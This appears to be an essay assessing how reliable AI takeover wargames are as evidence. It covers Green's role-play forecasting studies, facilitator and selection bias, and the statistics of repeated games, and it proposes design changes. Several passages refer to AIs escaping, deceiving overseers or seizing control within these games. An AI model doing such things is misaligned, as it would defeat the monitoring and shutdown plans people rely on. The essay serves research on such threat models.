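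To show that a game changes minds, organisers need to survey players before the game, after it and again some months later, and compare them with a group that, for example, only read the scenario. Intelligence Rising surveys its players, but the evaluation of the game's effect on them had not yet been published when Gruetzemacher and colleagues published their study of the facilitators' lessons. One person who had played both a 90-minute game and the AI Futures Project's exercise, which took more than six hours, thought they had maybe learned about as much from the short one. If that were generally true, organisers could teach four times as many people in the same time.

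A change of mind doesn't show that the new opinion is right, since a vivid game about a false scenario could be as convincing as one about a realistic scenario. Players can also dismiss accurate results. In 1999 the New Zealand company Contact Energy had its executives role-play the managers of rival electricity generators. They found the resulting behaviour so implausible that they disregarded it, and later learned "to our cost" that it had been an accurate forecast.

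Prediction needs the most evidence, because someone has to compare many forecasts with what actually happened.

### Can role-play predict what people decide?

The company's story comes from *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (Green, 2002), which is also the main test of role-play as a forecasting method. Kesten Green compared three ways of predicting the outcomes of six real conflicts. Everyone received a short description of a conflict and a list of possible decisions. One group, mostly students, chose the decision they thought most likely. Game theorists, who study strategic choices mathematically, did the same by email.

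Other people, again mostly students, acted out the conflict. Each received one role and read about it before reading about the conflict. They then met the other parties and negotiated until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour. In a pay dispute between nurses and their managers, each group had two managers, two union negotiators and a mediator, who stepped in if the two sides hadn't agreed after 30 minutes. Each group's decision counted as one forecast.

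The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37%, and the people using unaided judgement 28%. Random guessing would have been right 27% of the time. The game theorists' lead over unaided judgement came from a single case, about a drug company and its customers, in which nobody played the customers. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) left that case out and added three new conflicts. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for the resulting eight conflicts.

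| Conflict | Random guess | Unaided judgement | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists demand state support | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in new steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| An employee's grievance over pay | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
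| Iraq and Syria dispute river water | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

Combining the role-plays gave even more accurate forecasts. The most common decision among the groups matched the real one in seven of the eight conflicts, while the game theorists' most common forecast was right in three. When Green asked 77 people beforehand how accurate each would be, their median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

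These results call for caution because, for six of the eight conflicts, the researchers drew up the list of options after the conflict had ended, and a writer who knows the ending can easily put hints of it into the material. In the other two, the football and nurses' disputes, the role-players averaged 71% and the game theorists about 40%, so hindsight probably doesn't explain the whole difference, although two conflicts are a very small sample.

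The game theorists may also not have done their best. Only 21 of the 558 people whom Green first contacted supplied forecasts, and they spent an average of nearly 40 minutes on each conflict. Green found no evidence that they had built formal models, so the experiments tested the judgment of game theorists more than game theory itself. That is a serious objection if the aim is to judge the theory, but less so if the aim is to choose between running a role-play and asking experts by email.

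Another objection is that role-play depends on its designer. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blog's summary of the debate, the critic Bolton argued that designing a role-play already requires knowledge of game theory. The designer has to decide who the parties are and what they want, which is fairly easy for a nurses' union and much harder for a superintelligence.

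The research also came from a small group of people. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting researcher, had collected much of the earlier data that Green used. In *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, Armstrong (2002) discloses that he told Green the journal would accept the paper if Green responded reasonably to the reviewers, because he feared they would otherwise reject an important but unwelcome finding. Replying to critics in *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green (2002) invited supporters of game theory to repeat the work, which would be a better safeguard than peer review.

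### Why a takeover is harder to predict

The conflicts Green studied were between humans and ended in a decision that participants could pick from a short list. Only one was between governments, the 1975 water dispute in which Iraq and Syria were massing troops on their border. In that case, the role-players were right in nine of ten attempts and the game theorists in six of eight, the smallest gap in the table. So even for an ordinary crisis between states, there is little evidence that role-play beats expert judgement.

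A takeover game also involves many decisions in sequence. If players had an independent 62% chance of getting each decision right, they would get five in a row right only 9% of the time. Mistakes might cancel out, but they might also make the rest of the game irrelevant.

The bigger difference is that nobody can yet check the games' results against real events, and by the time that is possible, the comparison may no longer be useful.

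Organisers could still test parts of a game. Before a session set in the next 12 to 18 months, as RAND's are, they could list events that the play might predict, such as whether a government restricts a model after a cyberattack. They could then wait and count how many predictions came true. A good record would make the human roles more believable, but it would be very little evidence that the AI's role was realistic.

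Running a game many times could also reveal a risk even when the most common ending is wrong. Armstrong recalls a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and its publisher. The estimated chance that the contract would be cancelled was 12% using unaided judgement and 42% using role-play. Agreement was the more likely outcome under both methods, but the contract was cancelled, and only the role-play had given the institute much reason to prepare for that.

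### The facilitator is a player too

When soldiers wargame a tank battle, the adjudicator can use rules based on the range of the guns and the results of earlier battles. Downes-Martin (2011), in *Adjudication*, points out that no such rules exist for a new kind of conflict. Adjudicators then have to decide how the world works, although they know no more about it than the players. They also control what each player finds out. Downes-Martin concludes that adjudicators are the dominant players in the game and should be studied as such.

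This applies strongly to takeover games. In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the people who wrote the scenario also set the pace of AI progress and supply the facilitator. A facilitator who thinks AIs will be superb hackers will let more break-ins succeed, and the players will leave with the impression that AIs are superb hackers. Players can dispute a ruling afterwards, but by then it has shaped the rest of the game.

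The facilitator also has very little time to judge an unusual plan, even when security researchers could argue for weeks about whether it would work. If a dozen players each make one move and the facilitator has ten minutes to settle them all, each move gets an average of 50 seconds.

Rubel separates games that strictly follow written rules from games in which umpires decide what happens. A game decided by umpires can reveal a flaw in a plan, but Rubel thinks it can't show who would win, partly because the umpires may steer events toward whatever the sponsor wants to examine.

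In the Naval War College's Global War Game of 2000, for example, players had to act very fast at the start of a conflict, while a small group of experts working for the organisers played the national leadership. The game's directors pressed this group to decide quickly and aggressively. The players won overwhelmingly, and the official judgement strongly favoured fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, thought the leadership's behaviour had been too unrealistic to support that conclusion. An AI takeover game would have the same problem if its president signed whatever the AI company needed in order to keep the game moving.

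Rubel accepts dice for things that really are matters of chance, such as whether a radar detects a ship, but objects to using them as a substitute for everything the designers have left out. In one student game, a small fleet crushed a larger one because its player rolled a one or a two on a ten-sided die five times running, which happens about three times in 10,000 attempts. Over a thousand games, that result would be recognizable as a fluke, but if a takeover game is played only once, an equally lucky escape by the AI could be what everyone talks about afterwards.

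Downes-Martin goes further than Rubel and doubts that players' decisions predict real ones at all, because people can't reliably say what they would do if they had different information. He proposes studying players' beliefs and reasons instead, which he hypothesizes change less than decisions do. Green's experiments are evidence against the strongest version of this doubt, since students' decisions often matched those of the real parties. But the students made those decisions themselves, without an umpire deciding what each move led to, so a takeover game becomes less like these experiments with every ruling its facilitator makes.

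### Who plays, and whose games get written up

People who volunteer for a game about AI takeover already take the idea seriously, and more and more of them know what to expect. Over four years, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising noticed that players were arriving with more knowledge of AI risk. Since April 2025, players have also been able to read *AI 2027* before a game based on it. If they then look for a deceptive AI, it may only be because they have read the scenario.

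Players who know the subject can still be bad at a role. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that even American players had trouble switching between presidents from different parties. Playing the leader of China is presumably harder. Rubel adds that players tend to be bolder than real commanders, because no lives are at stake and nothing follows the last move. In a takeover game, this would make reckless companies and nuclear strikes more common than they would be in reality.

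Most games leave no public record. Some take place under the Chatham House Rule, and of the AI Futures Project's hundred or so games, only a handful have detailed public accounts. Players are more likely to write about an exciting game. Suppose 30 of 100 games end in a dramatic takeover, and players write up one in ten of those but only one in fifty of the others. Takeovers would make up about 68% of the published accounts.

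Organisers have preferences too. Downes-Martin (2012) warns in *Your boss, players and sponsor* that all three can damage a game if they are powerful enough to interfere. Intelligence Rising's stated purposes are to explore possible futures and to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI. A run of dull, safe games might be a useful finding about possible futures, but it would be awkward for raising awareness of the risks.

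An AI company that runs its own games has the opposite temptation, to overlook bad news. Before the battle of Midway in 1942, the Japanese navy held a wargame in which someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the fleet during its attack. The planners had no time to start again and apparently ignored the question. They didn't order more searches in the area where the carriers might be. Rubel therefore recommends that somebody without a stake in the results sponsor a game, or at least analyse it.

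### What can 43 games establish?

All four of RAND's groups in Robot Insurgency discussed who was behind the attack. If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *f* of all the games people could play under the same conditions, the chance of seeing it in all of four independent games is *f*^4. This is below 5% if *f* is less than 0.05^(1/4), or about 47%. Four out of four therefore lets us say, with 95% confidence, that the behaviour occurs in at least 47% of such games, which is a much weaker claim than that players always do it.

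If something happens in 43 out of 43 games, the lower bound on its probability rises to 0.05^(1/43), or about 93%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the theft of AI models or algorithmic secrets was among the most common events across all their games. If it happened in every game, and the games were independent, it would be a very regular feature of Intelligence Rising.

But the games share rules, facilitators and much of their scenario. Statisticians have a rough correction for this. If the results of any two games in a series have a correlation of ρ, then *n* games are worth about

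*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an invented correlation of 0.2, 43 games are worth about 4.6, and the lower bound falls from 93% to 52%. A modest similarity between the games thus removes most of the benefit of having played so many.

Even with this correction, the results apply only to games of the same kind. Almost any group that received RAND's briefing would have discussed who was behind the attack, so running another fifty groups would bring the lower bound to about 95%, but we would learn little about a real cabinet. In Intelligence Rising, every team has cyber power, so players are constantly reminded that they can hack one another.

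Another limit of the Intelligence Rising study is that the facilitators whose memories it relies on also helped design the game. They report that running the games made them much more worried about a race to build AI, but they had designed the game around such a race, so this is only weak evidence that the real race is more dangerous than they first thought. They also report becoming more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. This change is more interesting because the victory rules don't obviously encourage it.

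Rubel's objection to counting results across games goes further than these calculations. He imagines two games in which several ships of the same type sink. In one, the umpires are studying how well the ship defends itself, while in the other they sink some ships only to see how commanders handle the reports. The navy would learn nothing about the ship by adding up the losses. Rubel prefers to combine what different games reveal about different parts of a problem, without giving extra weight to whatever happens most often. On that view, the Singapore Agreement and the secret projects on smuggled chips are both useful warnings about treaties, but we can't use them to estimate what share of treaties will fail.

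### Designing better games

A sensible first change would be to have two outsiders, rather than the scenario's writers, separately estimate each important move's chance of success. Perhaps one could be someone who expects takeover to be easy and the other someone who expects it to be hard. The facilitator could roll dice using the average and record both estimates. If one outsider gave an escape a 10% chance and the other gave it 80%, readers would learn more from that disagreement than from the roll.

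Written rules limiting resources would leave less to judgement. In The Endgame, a company could release a new model by declaring that it had. *Thoughts on AI safety megagame design* suggests making players spend chip factories, infrastructure, computing power, talent and money on their moves. An escaped AI would then need enough computing power to run on, and a government that shut down its data centres would see which resources it had given up. Designers could easily choose the wrong amounts, but critics could at least see them and propose others.

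The complaints that survival is too easy and that takeover is too easy call for opposite changes, so organisers should make both. A team with experts in computer security, machine learning and negotiation could play the AI, and it might have several days to plan moves that the humans must answer in half an hour. A reader of the megagame proposal suggested letting an online audience play the AI together. A crowd would think of more plans than one person, but it would probably be bad at keeping them secret.

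In return, the starting position should include the precautions a real company or government would already have, such as monitoring and a shutdown plan. People from both camps could agree on these before play and write down which result would change their minds. Otherwise, whichever camp loses can blame the starting position.

Repeating games takes more resources. Suppose slower AI progress raises the humans' survival rate from 30% to 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting even this large a difference at the usual 5% significance level, organisers would need about 42 independent games at each speed. That is 84 games in total, nearly as many as the AI Futures Project had run by July 2026 across all versions of its game.

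Shorter games make this more practical. Organisers could start many groups from the same point, change one fact, and stop after a single decision, as Green did. For example, the groups could play an AI company's leaders, with half told that their rival is two months behind and half told two weeks. The organisers would then count how many groups in each half delay their model for more tests. This could show whether a longer lead makes people more careful, but not what would eventually happen to the world.

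Finally, organisers should announce each game in advance and publish a log afterwards, even if the game was boring. The log could leave out names and sensitive details but include the starting position, every move, the players' reasons for it, the odds the adjudicators gave it and the dice roll. New adjudicators could then judge the same moves without seeing the original rulings. If they let the humans catch the AI in a game that originally ended in a takeover, that would show how much the ending had depended on the facilitator.
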